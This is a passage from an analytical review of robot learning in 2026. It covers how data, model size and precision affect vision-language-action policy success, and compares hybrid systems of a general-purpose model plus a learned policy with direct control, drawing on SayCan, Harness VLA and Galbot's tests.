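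This loss measures how closely the policy imitates the demonstrator, but a robot can imitate well and still fail the task. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, found that the error between a policy's actions and the expert's did not reliably track success. In a test by Yu and colleagues, two policies had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, but one plugged in a charger nine times out of ten and the other only four. Developers therefore cannot judge a policy by its loss alone and have to test it on a robot.

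### Breadth from more hours

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, trained a policy called LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation from nine types of two-armed robot. They pretrained versions on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of data and tested them on 25 tasks with real robots. Success rose throughout this range with no sign of levelling off, and the trend was roughly the same for three types of robot.

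However, success rates were still low. On the full benchmark of 100 tasks, the best version completed 16.9 per cent of attempts, even after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations per task. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 13.0 per cent with the same fine-tuning data. On one type of robot, LingBot-VLA completed one task in all 15 trials but failed every trial of dozens of others. It often completed part of a task, with average progress of 35 per cent. Performance can therefore still be improving with scale while remaining far below the level a useful robot needs.

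The electronics company Xiaomi avoided most of the cost of teleoperation by having people do the tasks themselves with handheld grippers. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes more than 100,000 hours of recordings collected this way in homes, shops, offices and factories. A vision-language model captioned all of them in about two weeks. Xiaomi then trained the policy on about 10,000 more hours, mostly from real robots, to teach it to move robot arms and follow ordinary instructions.

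Xiaomi's scaling tests used only about 20,000 hours of the handheld data because computing power was limited. Its engineers pretrained a 5-billion-parameter policy on different fractions of that data, then tested it on four household jobs, such as putting away shoes, in rooms and with objects that were not in the training data.

| Handheld data (hours) | Success rate in new rooms (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26 |
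| 2,500 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 69 |
| 20,000 | 75 |

The first 2,500 hours of handheld data doubled the success rate. The gain was largest on the shoe task, which the policy never completed without handheld data but completed in 75 per cent of attempts with all 20,000 hours. This is good evidence that handheld data can carry over to robots, and that it helps with contact as well as recognising objects.

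The same figures are less encouraging about reliability. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47 to 25 per cent, or by about a fifth with each doubling. If that continued, 90 per cent success would take roughly 400,000 hours and 99 per cent roughly 800 million, close to the total in Goldberg's 100,000-year estimate. The projection is crude, since a last score of 78 per cent instead of 75 would bring the figure for 99 per cent below 100 million hours. Still, either figure is far too large for a company to reach 99 per cent in unfamiliar rooms just by collecting more of the same data.

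### New tasks from old skills

Robots would need far less training to learn a wide range of tasks if they could recombine what they know. A robot that had learned ten actions and ten appliances separately might be able to do up to a hundred tasks after twenty lessons. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes what the company considers the first signs of this ability. Its policy used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and enabled a new type of robot to fold laundry without laundry-folding data from that robot. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks* quotes Levine saying that once a model begins to recombine skills, its capabilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data".

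The best-known demonstration involved putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. According to BusinessGhana, Physical Intelligence's researchers searched the training data afterwards and found only two relevant episodes. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a clip from DROID, a public dataset of robot demonstrations, in which an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside. The Decoder considers this very close to the sweet potato task, while Physical Intelligence calls the episodes "quite different".

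Both descriptions are reasonable. The robot and the object were different, but the sequence of actions was much the same. If π0.7 learned the sequence from one or two clips of another robot, it learned very efficiently but did not invent the sequence. Physical Intelligence could test this by retraining the policy without the clips, but retraining a large model to answer one question is expensive.

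The simulated benchmark RoboCasa365 gives a cleaner measurement. It sets kitchen tasks and leaves some combinations of steps out of its official training data. Xiaomi's policy completed 80.2 per cent of attempts at single-skill tasks, 57.1 per cent at familiar multi-step tasks and 32.1 per cent at unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar tasks, the next best policy completed 14.9 per cent and π0.5 completed 1.2 per cent. Xiaomi's policy can evidently recombine skills to some extent, although the handheld recordings may contain similar tasks. It was still much less successful on new combinations.

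### Reliability from practice

The highest success rates come from the company Generalist. Its *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, describes a model pretrained on more than half a million hours of data from people wearing low-cost recording devices, with no robot data. For each new task, the company adds about one hour of robot data. The model has to learn both the task and the robot's body from that hour.

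Generalist compared versions of its system on three tasks. The model without pretraining was a version of GEN-0, GEN-1's predecessor, trained from scratch.

| Task | No pretraining (%) | GEN-0 (%) | GEN-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |

The improvement from no pretraining to GEN-0 is strong evidence that pretraining on human activity helps, because the two versions have the same design. The cause of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to identify. Generalist used more data and computing power, but it also improved its algorithms, let the model learn from its own attempts, added human guidance and changed the software that runs the model. The company says GEN-1 is better described as a system than as a model.

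These are company figures, and Generalist does not give the number of trials behind each percentage. But it reports long runs without human help, including 200 boxes in a row. A robot that failed 1.5 per cent of the time would complete such a run only about once in 20 tries, so 99 per cent is believable for that task unless the company picked its best run. GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier systems. At that speed and a 99 per cent success rate, a robot working without a break would still fail on about three boxes an hour. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it has tried do not reach 99 per cent and that some jobs need even higher rates.

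Xiaomi tested its policy in new rooms without further training and reported 75 per cent, while Generalist trained on each task before testing and reported 99 per cent, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The results suggest that broad data gives a robot a good start and that practice on the particular job makes it reliable, although Generalist has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of practice. This interpretation is close to Sutton's view that machines should learn from their own experience.

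### What a larger model adds

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of model size by using six vision-language models, with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, as a policy's backbone. They froze each model and trained the same action part on the same demonstrations. The table gives average success rates on three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects or surroundings of LIBERO tasks after training, while RoboCasa tests the policies in unfamiliar kitchens.

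| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-PRO (%) | RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations per task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 91.2 | 29.3 | 45.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 | 90.7 | 23.3 | 42.8 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 8 | 93.7 | 31.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 | 93.6 | 22.8 | 43.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 32 | 94.0 | 30.1 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 96.1 | 45.1 | 54.9 |

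The largest model performed best on all three benchmarks. Its lead was greatest on LIBERO-PRO, where conditions differed from training, but it still failed more than half the time there.

The largest model also needed fewer demonstrations. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded in 87.8 per cent of attempts after 10 demonstrations per task, while the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model reached 85.6 per cent after 50. With five demonstrations, the largest model succeeded in 77.4 per cent of attempts and the 2-billion-parameter model in 39.4 per cent. With 50, however, the 32-billion-parameter Cosmos model almost matched the largest model, at 95.2 per cent against 95.4. LIBERO may be too easy to reveal a difference at that point, because on RoboCasa the largest model's lead grew from about five points to nine as the number of demonstrations rose from 30 to 100.

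These results do not show that size itself caused the improvement. Between 2 and 32 billion parameters, RoboCasa scores barely changed, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse on LIBERO-PRO than either of the smallest models. Scores jumped only with the 552-billion-parameter model, which belongs to a different family. It has a different design, uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and represented each RoboCasa observation with 568 tokens instead of 212. Any of these differences, or better training data, could explain part of its lead. A fair test of size would compare several models from one family, trained the same way, with up to hundreds of billions of parameters.

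Xiaomi made a similar comparison on a smaller scale. In its household tests, the success rate rose from 61 per cent with the 2-billion-parameter version to 75 with 5 billion and 79 with 10 billion. The action part grew along with the backbone, so these results do not isolate the backbone's effect either. Model size affected the error on held-out demonstrations less than data did, and Xiaomi's engineers concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

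Yu and colleagues also tested three backbones on a real two-armed robot, which had to pick up a phone charger, pass it to its other hand and plug it into a power strip. One backbone came from π0.5, which is smaller than the DeepSeek model but had already been trained on a large amount of robot data.

| Backbone | Charger near its usual position | Charger or power strip moved | Median time when successful (s) |
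|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 147 |
| π0.5 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 132 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 114 |

The times refer to the charger's usual position, where every failure happened during insertion. The gap between nine successes and four is not conclusive, because with only ten trials each, two equally good policies would differ by that much or more about 6 per cent of the time. The difference between nine and eight is not meaningful. If the pattern holds in larger tests, a small backbone with robot experience can do almost as well as a huge one without it. A developer could then choose whichever is cheaper, or combine the two, which Yu and colleagues did not try.

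The large backbone was fast enough to control the robot. On RoboCasa, the policy took 216 milliseconds to produce each sequence of movements, compared with 115 for the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model. The policy avoids the long delays of direct control because it does not reason in text and the backbone processes the images only once per sequence. But it needed four high-end graphics processors instead of one. On the real robot, it finished sooner despite its longer computing time because it spent less time aligning the plug.

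### The data cost of precision

Xu and colleagues studied precision by keeping the task the same and changing only its tolerance. In simulation, a robot arm had to push a square peg into a square hole with a clearance of 4 to 10 mm. A scripted expert that knew the exact position of every object supplied the demonstrations. For each clearance and each number of demonstrations $N$, a new policy learned the task from scratch. At any one clearance, the success rate $S$ followed a power law:

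$$\log(1-S) = a \log N + b$$

Xu and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, but their numbers make sense only with base 2. At 10 mm, the fitted values are $a = -0.72$ and $b = 5.08$. For 200 demonstrations, natural logarithms would give a failure rate of 354 per cent, and base 10 an even more absurd one. Base 2 gives 75 per cent. The number of demonstrations needed for 90 per cent success at 10 mm is then

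$$N = 2^{(5.08 + 3.32)/0.72} \approx 3{,}260$$

where 3.32 is the base-2 logarithm of 10. The same calculation with the fitted values for the other clearances gives the following table.

| Clearance (mm) | Success with 2,000 demonstrations (%) | Failures removed by doubling the data (%) | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 39 | 3,260 |
| 7 | 74 | 33 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 59 | 29 | 36,000 |
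| 5 | 50 | 22 | 195,000 |
| 4 | 40 | 12 | 25 million |

Reducing the clearance from 10 to 5 mm multiplies the required data by 60. If a demonstration took 20 seconds, 195,000 of them would take almost 1,100 hours, for one task that the robot would still fail one time in ten. At 4 mm, the total would be about 140,000 hours. Many assembly jobs need clearances well below a millimetre. Engineers have traditionally achieved these with hand-written control based on models of force and position, which needs no demonstrations.

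The figures in the last column are uncertain because the largest training set that Xu and colleagues list has 2,000 demonstrations. Even the figure for 10 mm is an extrapolation, and the one for 5 mm is about a hundred times beyond the tested range. Each point also comes from a single training run. The results for 2,000 demonstrations are more reliable, and they show success falling from 86 per cent to 40 per cent as the hole gets tighter. Extra data helps least at the tightest clearance.

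A second formula describes how the required data depends on the clearance $P$:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

For 90 per cent success, $m$ is 28.62, $n$ is 7.42 and $c$ is 2.35 mm. These values give about 2,300 demonstrations at 10 mm and 305,000 at 5 mm, roughly in line with the first formula. As the clearance approaches $c$, the required number of demonstrations grows without bound, so Xu and colleagues call $c$ the limit precision of the whole system. The formula fits very closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they fitted it to only five clearances and took many of the data requirements from the first formula's extrapolations. Nobody has yet tested a policy at 2.35 mm to see whether the limit exists.

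### How engineers can move the limit

The more useful finding is that $c$ changed when Xu and colleagues changed the system.

| System | Estimated limit $c$ (mm) |
|---|---|
| No wrist camera | 3.85 |
| Original system | 2.35 |
| More direct expert | 1.27 |
| Less variation in the task | 1.00 |

A wrist camera helps because a policy can correct only the errors it can detect. The fixed camera's images were 256 pixels wide. If each image covered a metre of the scene, a pixel would be about 4 mm across, and a 2 mm misalignment could be almost invisible. A camera close to the peg captures the missing detail, which more demonstrations from the fixed camera would not add.

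The choice of scripted expert also affected the quality of the training data. The original script paused at the hole and made two small corrections before inserting the peg. It succeeded about 98 per cent of the time at 5 mm, but its demonstrations were ambiguous. Nearly identical images could come just before a correction or just before the final push, so they did not show which movement the policy should copy. The second script inserted the peg in one direct movement. It succeeded only about half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept only the successful attempts, which made better training data than the original script's demonstrations. Collecting more demonstrations from the original script would have repeated the same ambiguity.

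Network size can also be a bottleneck. In another task, the robot had to roll a ball into a target area. With a small network, success did not improve predictably with more data. A larger network restored the power law, so data and model size had to grow together in this task.

The charger test by Yu and colleagues suggests that the 2.35 mm limit does not apply to robots in general. A plug fits its socket with much less than 2 mm to spare, yet the best policy inserted it nine times out of ten. That policy had a pretrained backbone and wrist cameras, and most of its demonstrations started near the same charger position. Reducing variation also lowered $c$ the most in the simulated peg task. When the researchers moved the charger or the power strip, success fell to 8 of 15, so part of the precision depended on a familiar layout.

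Xu and colleagues tested only imitation. A robot that practises may learn corrections that no demonstrator showed it. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented a method for precise manipulation that uses reinforcement learning on the robot. If practice sharply reduces the data needed, the curse would apply to learning from demonstrations but not to learned control as a whole.

### Scaling world models

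Scaling could also improve a robot's ability to predict the effects of its actions. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of activity from 12 types of robot. The models are based on LeCun's JEPA design. The robot receives its goal as a picture, and planning towards it with the largest model takes several seconds.

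The prediction error fell with computing power $C$ according to

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

where $E$ is the floor. Unlike in an ordinary scaling law, the exponent here changes as $C$ grows, so the curve can flatten sooner. Zholus and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones. Its predictions were two to three times as accurate as those of an ordinary power law. On simulated kitchens, the ordinary law put the floor at 0.075, while the new one put it at 0.171. A developer who relied on the ordinary law would therefore have expected too much from a larger model.

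The largest models were already close to the floor, which supports the claim that adding computing power can stop helping when the data and training method stay the same. Zholus and colleagues had trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from the models' own earlier predictions. When they increased this to ten steps near the end of training and added sharper images, the estimated floor fell, just as a different training method had moved the limit in the peg task.

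Some abilities appeared only above a certain amount of computing power. In simulation, moving the arm to a position required about $10^{20}$ operations, and going around an obstacle began to work at about $10^{21}$. No model with less than about $10^{22}$ operations could push an object towards a target. These thresholds are a reason not to judge world models by their smallest versions.

On a real robot, the largest model grasped an object in 67 per cent of attempts, lifted it in 50 per cent, and picked it up and placed it elsewhere in 27 per cent. π0.5 succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts at grasping, 0 per cent at lifting, and 53 per cent at picking and placing. The comparison is rough because π0.5 received written instructions instead of a picture. Zholus and colleagues suspect that it did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the DROID data used to fine-tune it. If so, π0.5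 may have been able to lift the object but failed to interpret the instruction.

### Do these scores measure physical understanding?

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, a paper from June, argue that this kind of uncertainty affects almost every VLA result. They divide a policy's work into two parts. The semantic part identifies the objects and the goal, and the physical part chooses movements that suit the objects' weight, friction and shape. They say that VLA research tacitly assumes

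$$\pi(a \mid z^{\mathrm{sem}}, z^{\mathrm{phys}}) \approx \pi(a \mid z^{\mathrm{sem}})$$

Given the semantic information $z^{\mathrm{sem}}$, the policy $\pi$ would choose nearly the same action $a$ with or without the physical information $z^{\mathrm{phys}}$. A success rate cannot show whether this is true. A policy may succeed because it has learned how objects behave, because it recognises the scene better, or because the test resembles its training data.

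The charger test has this problem because the larger backbone may have improved the robot's understanding of contact between plug and socket, or it may have located the socket more accurately. The air fryer dispute is similar, since The Decoder suspects that the training data resembled the test. Chen and colleagues are right that more trials of the same kind would not resolve either case.

The claim that a model trained on images and text cannot encode physical properties at any scale is overstated. Pictures often give clues to weight and friction, since a full glass looks different from an empty one and a wet plate shines. Text also describes which materials are slippery. VLAs train on robot data as well, which shows the consequences of actions. The argument is more convincing for properties that leave no visible trace, such as the weight of a closed box.

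As a remedy, they propose keeping the instruction and the appearance of the scene the same while changing the physics, or the reverse. The peg experiment by Xu and colleagues comes fairly close, because only the clearance changed between tests, but it used single-task policies rather than a VLA. To test a general policy, an experimenter could give the robot several identical-looking cups with lids, some empty and some full of sand, and ask it for a heavier one. Choosing correctly would show that the robot understood the instruction and had found a way to compare the weights, for instance by lifting each cup. The experimenter could separately measure whether it then carried the full cup without letting it slip.

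## Comparisons of robots with and without specialised modules

When a robot carries a cup safely, its success may be due to a general-purpose model, a learned policy or the way engineers connected them. A success rate for the whole system does not show how much each contributed. To find out, several groups since 2022 have tried removing or replacing one part and repeating the same tasks. Their designs differ mainly in the interface, meaning what the part that selects actions passes to the part that controls movement.

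### Choosing from a list of skills

Google's SayCan system gives a language model a fixed menu. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, drew up 551 short skills for a one-armed kitchen robot, such as "find a sponge", and used the most dependable ones. Each skill comes with a learned estimate of its chance of success in the current scene. The language model never moves the arm. It rates how likely each skill is to be the right next step, and the system multiplies the two numbers:

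$$\text{score} = p(\text{useful} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{success} \mid \text{scene})$$

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

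The robot looks for a sponge. Once it has found one, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.8, and that skill would have the highest score, at 0.4 or more. The process repeats until the system selects "done".

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. The system chose a correct plan for 84 per cent of them, and the robot carried out 74 per cent. Without the success estimates, the share of correct plans fell to 67 per cent. The fall was steepest, from 64 to 18 per cent, for instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room. When the researchers instead removed the language model and gave the whole instruction to a learned policy, the robot completed none. With a weaker language model and the same skills, execution fell from 74 to 61 per cent.

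SayCan can only perform tasks that its list of skills covers. A robot without a skill for moving a can slightly to the right cannot do it, even if the language model interprets the request correctly. Adding a skill does not ensure that the robot can perform it reliably. After researchers added skills for using drawers, the system planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

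### Programs, sentences and numbers

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the menu with a programming language. Their model writes a short Python program that calls functions for finding objects and moving the gripper. To move a can a bit to the right, the program moves the gripper towards the can until it holds it, reads the gripper's position, moves it 10 cm to the right and releases the can. The model can also write a loop that moves the robot sideways until it sees an apple, or choose a higher speed when the user says "faster". None of this requires new robot training.

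A program still depends on the functions it calls. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, argues that the central difficulty is that code is discrete and symbolic, while movement is continuous and uncertain. Closing a gripper is easy to program, but lifting a slice of cheese without tearing it is much harder.

Physical Intelligence's *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) leaves such movements to a learned policy, π0, which takes commands in plain language. A vision-language model looks at the scene and writes a short command for π0 to carry out, such as "pick up one slice of bread". It writes a new command every second, or as soon as the user speaks, so the robot can respond to "that's not trash" by putting a bowl back.

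The researchers tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. The person scoring the trials did not know which method was running. Hi Robot followed instructions better than π0 alone, even when π0 had trained on the same synthetic requests, so the extra data does not explain the whole gain. GPT-4o, a larger model, did worse at deciding what the robot should do next. It had to choose from a list of common skills and often lost track once the robot began to move. But it also had not been fine-tuned on robot data, so the list may not have been the main problem.

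In Figure AI's Helix, the slow model instead passes numbers to a 200 Hz policy that controls a humanoid's upper body, including individual fingers. In its *Helix* announcement, Figure calls it the first VLA to control all of these at a high rate. Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025) also combines a vision-language module with a network that generates movements. Numbers can convey details that a short sentence would leave out, such as the exact tilt of a cup, but an engineer cannot interpret them to check whether the slow model misunderstood the request.

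### A learned policy as a tool

*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a learned policy one of several tools that a general-purpose model can call. Six of the model's commands run hand-written controllers, for example to move the gripper to a point or turn the wrist. A seventh, `VLA_ACT`, hands control to the policy for a short burst when the robot has to grasp or press something. If the grasp fails, the model can move the arm back and call the policy again. The policy is frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer change.

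The main test used LIBERO-Pro tasks with changed instructions or swapped object positions. The policy alone completed 50.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 72.1 per cent when directed by GPT-5.5, 82.4 by Claude Opus 4.7 and 92.6 by GPT-6 Astra. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, adding Claude raised the policy's success rate only from 95.3 to 96.0 per cent. The general-purpose model therefore helped mainly when conditions changed. Without it, the policy tended to repeat what it had done in training, even when the instruction named a different object.

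Part of the gain came from rehearsal. Before the test, the model practised each task on one layout, where it could restart, and saved the sequence that worked in its notes. On one group of tasks with swapped positions, Claude succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts with its notes and 31 per cent without them. When the instructions changed, the difference was much smaller, at 87 per cent with notes and 79 per cent without.

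A stronger general-purpose model improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. In the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa365, replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra at low reasoning effort raised success on unfamiliar multi-step tasks from 13.8 to 42.5 per cent but lowered it on familiar multi-step tasks from 61.3 to 43.8 per cent. Overall success rose by only two percentage points.

Harness VLA shows that a policy can do better under a general-purpose model than alone. Critics of scaling, however, claim that a general-purpose model does better with a policy than without one. Testing that claim requires running the same model both ways.

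### The Galbot comparison

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), published by the robotics company Galbot in September 2026, compares direct control by Astra, hybrid control by Astra and the learned policy π0.5, and control by π0.5 alone. In the hybrid version for RoboDojo, π0.5 proposes the next 50 control steps (two seconds of movement). Astra either lets the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 steps or replaces them with a correction of up to five steps.

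| Simulated benchmark | Measure | Direct | Hybrid | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (two arms, 10 tasks) | Success (%) | 26 | 48 | 15.67 |
| Dexterous hands (10 tasks) | Score out of 100 | 16.6 | 61.6 | 44.2 |
| RoboCasa365 (mobile robot, 15 tasks) | Success (%) | 33.3 | 38.7 | 22.7 |
| RoboLab (one arm, 10 tasks) | Success (%) | 98 | 92 | 36 |

Each method made five attempts at each task, except π0.5 on RoboDojo, for which Galbot reweighted published results to match its ten tasks. The dexterous scores include partial credit, so they are not success rates.

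On RoboDojo, the hybrid succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts and direct control in 13, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The gain was largest in tasks that need coordinated or careful contact. The hybrid succeeded in all five attempts at throwing bottles away and all five at folding clothes, while direct control succeeded in one and two respectively. The hybrid built three of five towers, a task in which Astra alone had failed every time. But direct control was better at sorting objects into categories, with five successes against three. Galbot's ten tasks suited π0.5 better than the full benchmark, on which π0.5's published average is 6.9 per cent.

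Astra generated or corrected only 14.4 per cent of the 42,750 control steps in the hybrid RoboDojo trials, and the other 85.6 per cent came directly from π0.5. On the dexterous tasks, Astra's share was 12.0 per cent. A few steps can still decide a trial, for example by moving a hand back over an object it has dropped. The figures also understate Astra's workload, because it had to review proposals that it left unchanged.

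The dexterous tasks used simulated hands with 22 controllable joints each. Galbot had fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each task. The hybrid scored higher than direct control on all ten tasks. It also scored higher than π0.5 on eight and tied with it on the other two. The hybrid scored 88 to π0.5's 48 at putting mahjong tiles in a basket, and 38 to 6 at standing an egg upright in a holder. Astra mostly intervened after a missed grasp, a dropped object or a failed placement.

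Galbot also tested whether Astra could turn an object already in the hand. Networks trained for this job by reinforcement learning kept a rotating cylinder within the allowed error 76.9 per cent of the time, while Astra did so 0.5 per cent of the time. Astra never lost its grip on a rectangular block but turned it too slowly. Turning an object requires some fingers to let go and move while others hold on, which Astra rarely managed. Its slower decisions may explain part of the gap, since the trained networks chose a new action at every step.

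### When a policy fits the task

On RoboLab the order reversed. Direct control succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, the hybrid in 46 and π0.5 in 18. Galbot's explanation is that a policy helps when its training fits the task. The π0.5 used on RoboDojo had trained on that benchmark's tasks, while the version used on RoboLab had trained only on the DROID dataset. Most RoboLab tasks involve picking up an object with one arm and putting it somewhere, which Astra could already do. In the hybrid, bad proposals from π0.5 only gave Astra errors to correct.

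This is plausible, but the RoboLab figures alone do not establish it. Three extra failures in 50 could easily be chance. Galbot also allowed repeat attempts for Astra, and two of the direct runs had a limit of 500 decisions instead of the usual 180. So the results are good evidence that the policy did not help on RoboLab, but weak evidence that it did harm. RoboLab's tasks are also physically easier than RoboDojo's, so two explanations are possible.

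RoboCasa365 separates them better because it tested the same robot and policy on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

| Task group | Direct | Hybrid | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, single-skill | 7 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Familiar, multi-step | 4 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Unfamiliar, multi-step | 14 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

On the familiar tasks, the hybrid succeeded 20 times and direct control 11 times. On the unfamiliar tasks, direct control succeeded 14 times and the hybrid 9 times. Galbot's explanation predicts this pattern, but the groups are small and the two Astra versions also differed in how they managed past observations. Galbot could test the explanation directly by training π0.5 on the unfamiliar tasks and repeating the comparison. If the explanation is right, the hybrid should then overtake direct control.

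Zhou and colleagues criticise hybrids for inheriting the limits of their learned policies, and the results on unfamiliar tasks also support this. On those tasks, the policy almost always failed on its own, and Astra did worse with the policy than without it.

### When two parts do worse than one

Astra sometimes made the wrong choice when accepting or rejecting π0.5's proposals, so the hybrid could do worse than either of its parts alone. In principle this should never happen, because Astra could reject every proposal, which would amount to direct control, or accept every proposal, which would leave π0.5 in control.

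The clearest case is a RoboCasa365 task in which the robot sets up a mug at a coffee machine. π0.5 alone succeeded in three of five attempts. The hybrid failed all five, although it started from the same positions and could use the same policy. On a task that involved washing lettuce, π0.5 succeeded twice and the hybrid never did. Astra, which made the final decisions in the hybrid, also failed every attempt at both tasks when it worked alone.

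A separate trial with two robot hands shows how this can happen. The hands had to stack disks on a peg, and Astra could correct a policy trained for the task. In one attempt, two of Astra's wrist corrections moved a disk away from the peg, and the disk started moving back towards it only after Astra returned control to the policy. The attempt succeeded because Astra did so in time. Adding a good policy to a good general-purpose model does not supply the separate skill of deciding when to intervene.

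### Nearly three hours for half a minute

Speed is the most obvious reason to give movement to a separate policy. Galbot measured the delay in an extreme case, where Astra had to plan how a simulated humanoid would walk on an obstacle course. For each half-second of movement, Astra had to supply 1,625 consistent numbers describing the body and its joints. A learned controller then tried to follow the plan.

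None of Astra's five attempts reached the goal. The last one lasted 30 simulated seconds and required 250 calls to the model, which took 39.86 seconds each on average:

$$250 \times 39.86 \text{ s} = 9{,}965 \text{ s} \approx 2.8 \text{ hours}$$

The simulator paused during every call, but a real robot would have fallen over waiting for the first answer. PASSAGE, a learned planner made for this task, reached the goal in 13 seconds of simulated time and took about 0.08 seconds per plan.

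Astra's computing took 332 times as long as the movement. To keep up with the movement, each call would have to finish in 0.12 seconds. Reaching that speed would take a little over eight years if the response time halved every year, or about two and a half years if it fell tenfold every year. Many tasks demand less speed. A robot can wait 40 seconds before picking up a cup from a table, but not before catching one that is slipping.

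Several methods shorten the delay, but each has drawbacks. One is to have the model reason less. In a Harness VLA test by Zhang and colleagues, turning reasoning off reduced the average planning time per attempt from 529 to 344 seconds, but success fell from 78.5 to 62.5 per cent. Another is to plan once and reuse the result. Harness VLA's Flash Mode replays a stored sequence of commands and uses a vision-language model only to find the objects. It succeeded in 72.6 per cent of attempts, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the best sequence for each task using the same layouts on which they reported results. Flash Mode also cannot handle problems that the stored sequence does not cover.

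Adding a policy does not always save time. On RoboDojo, the hybrid used 45 per cent fewer tokens than direct control because Astra had fewer movements to work out. On RoboCasa365, however, it made a median of 108 requests to the model per attempt, against 85 for direct control, because reviewing proposals also takes time.

For many slow tasks, the delay seems temporary. Yu and colleagues' 552-billion-parameter policy responds quickly, so model size alone does not cause the delay. But a robot that is losing its balance has to respond within milliseconds. According to Alex Knowledge Base's *Introducing Helix 02*, a secondary summary, Figure has added to Helix a learned network that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Robots will probably still need a fast layer like this even if large models become much quicker. Developers could train that layer together with the rest of the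 system, though, so the need for speed does not by itself justify a separately built module.

### Do larger models absorb the modules?

Supporters of scaling expect larger models to absorb today's modules, as happened with hand-designed features in computer vision. Shi and colleagues, who developed the modular system Hi Robot, offer some support for this view. The system's two halves have almost the same architecture, and they call the separation "not fundamental". They suggest combining the halves into one model that switches between deciding what to do and moving the robot.

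General-purpose models can already do some jobs that earlier systems gave to separate modules. SayCan needed a separate network to judge which actions were possible, and Code as Policies relied on an object detector. Astra can often do both from camera images. It also outperformed specialised policies in Galbot's navigation tests. Given a written route, it reached the destination in 46 of 50 attempts on one dataset, while the best specialised policies did so in 36. When searching for named objects, it succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts, against 33 for the next best, though it often took long detours. Some of the specialised policies ran with different cameras from the ones their developers had used, which may have lowered their scores. Still, a separate policy for choosing where to go is becoming harder to justify on success rate alone.

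General-purpose models have taken over much less of the specialised modules' work in controlling movement. Astra failed when it had to choose the position of every joint in a walking body. It succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts at humanoid tasks, such as picking up objects and passing them from hand to hand, when it only chose targets for the wrists, ankles and fingers and a learned controller coordinated the body. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that whole-body coordination will be one of the last jobs a general-purpose model takes over.

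Companies that could merge everything into one model still divide the work between modules. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* pairs a reasoning model with a VLA and gives each "a specialist role". Figure's system has gone from two layers to three. In JustRUA, Astra's best results on RoboDojo relied on a separate depth network and geometry code that Astra wrote itself. Zhang and colleagues, who first ran Astra on RoboDojo, conclude that Astra challenges the strict division between a planner and a motor policy but does not remove the need for fast, precise, pretrained control.

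Stronger general-purpose models can improve hybrids as well as direct control, so better scores for direct control alone will not show that modules are disappearing. In Harness VLA, the score on LIBERO-Pro rose from 72.1 to 92.6 per cent while the policy stayed frozen. Researchers would need to repeat Galbot's comparison with each new model on the same tasks. If direct control catches up with the hybrid on jobs such as folding clothes and building towers, the larger model will have absorbed the module's role. If both improve and the gap stays, the module is still contributing something that the larger model lacks.

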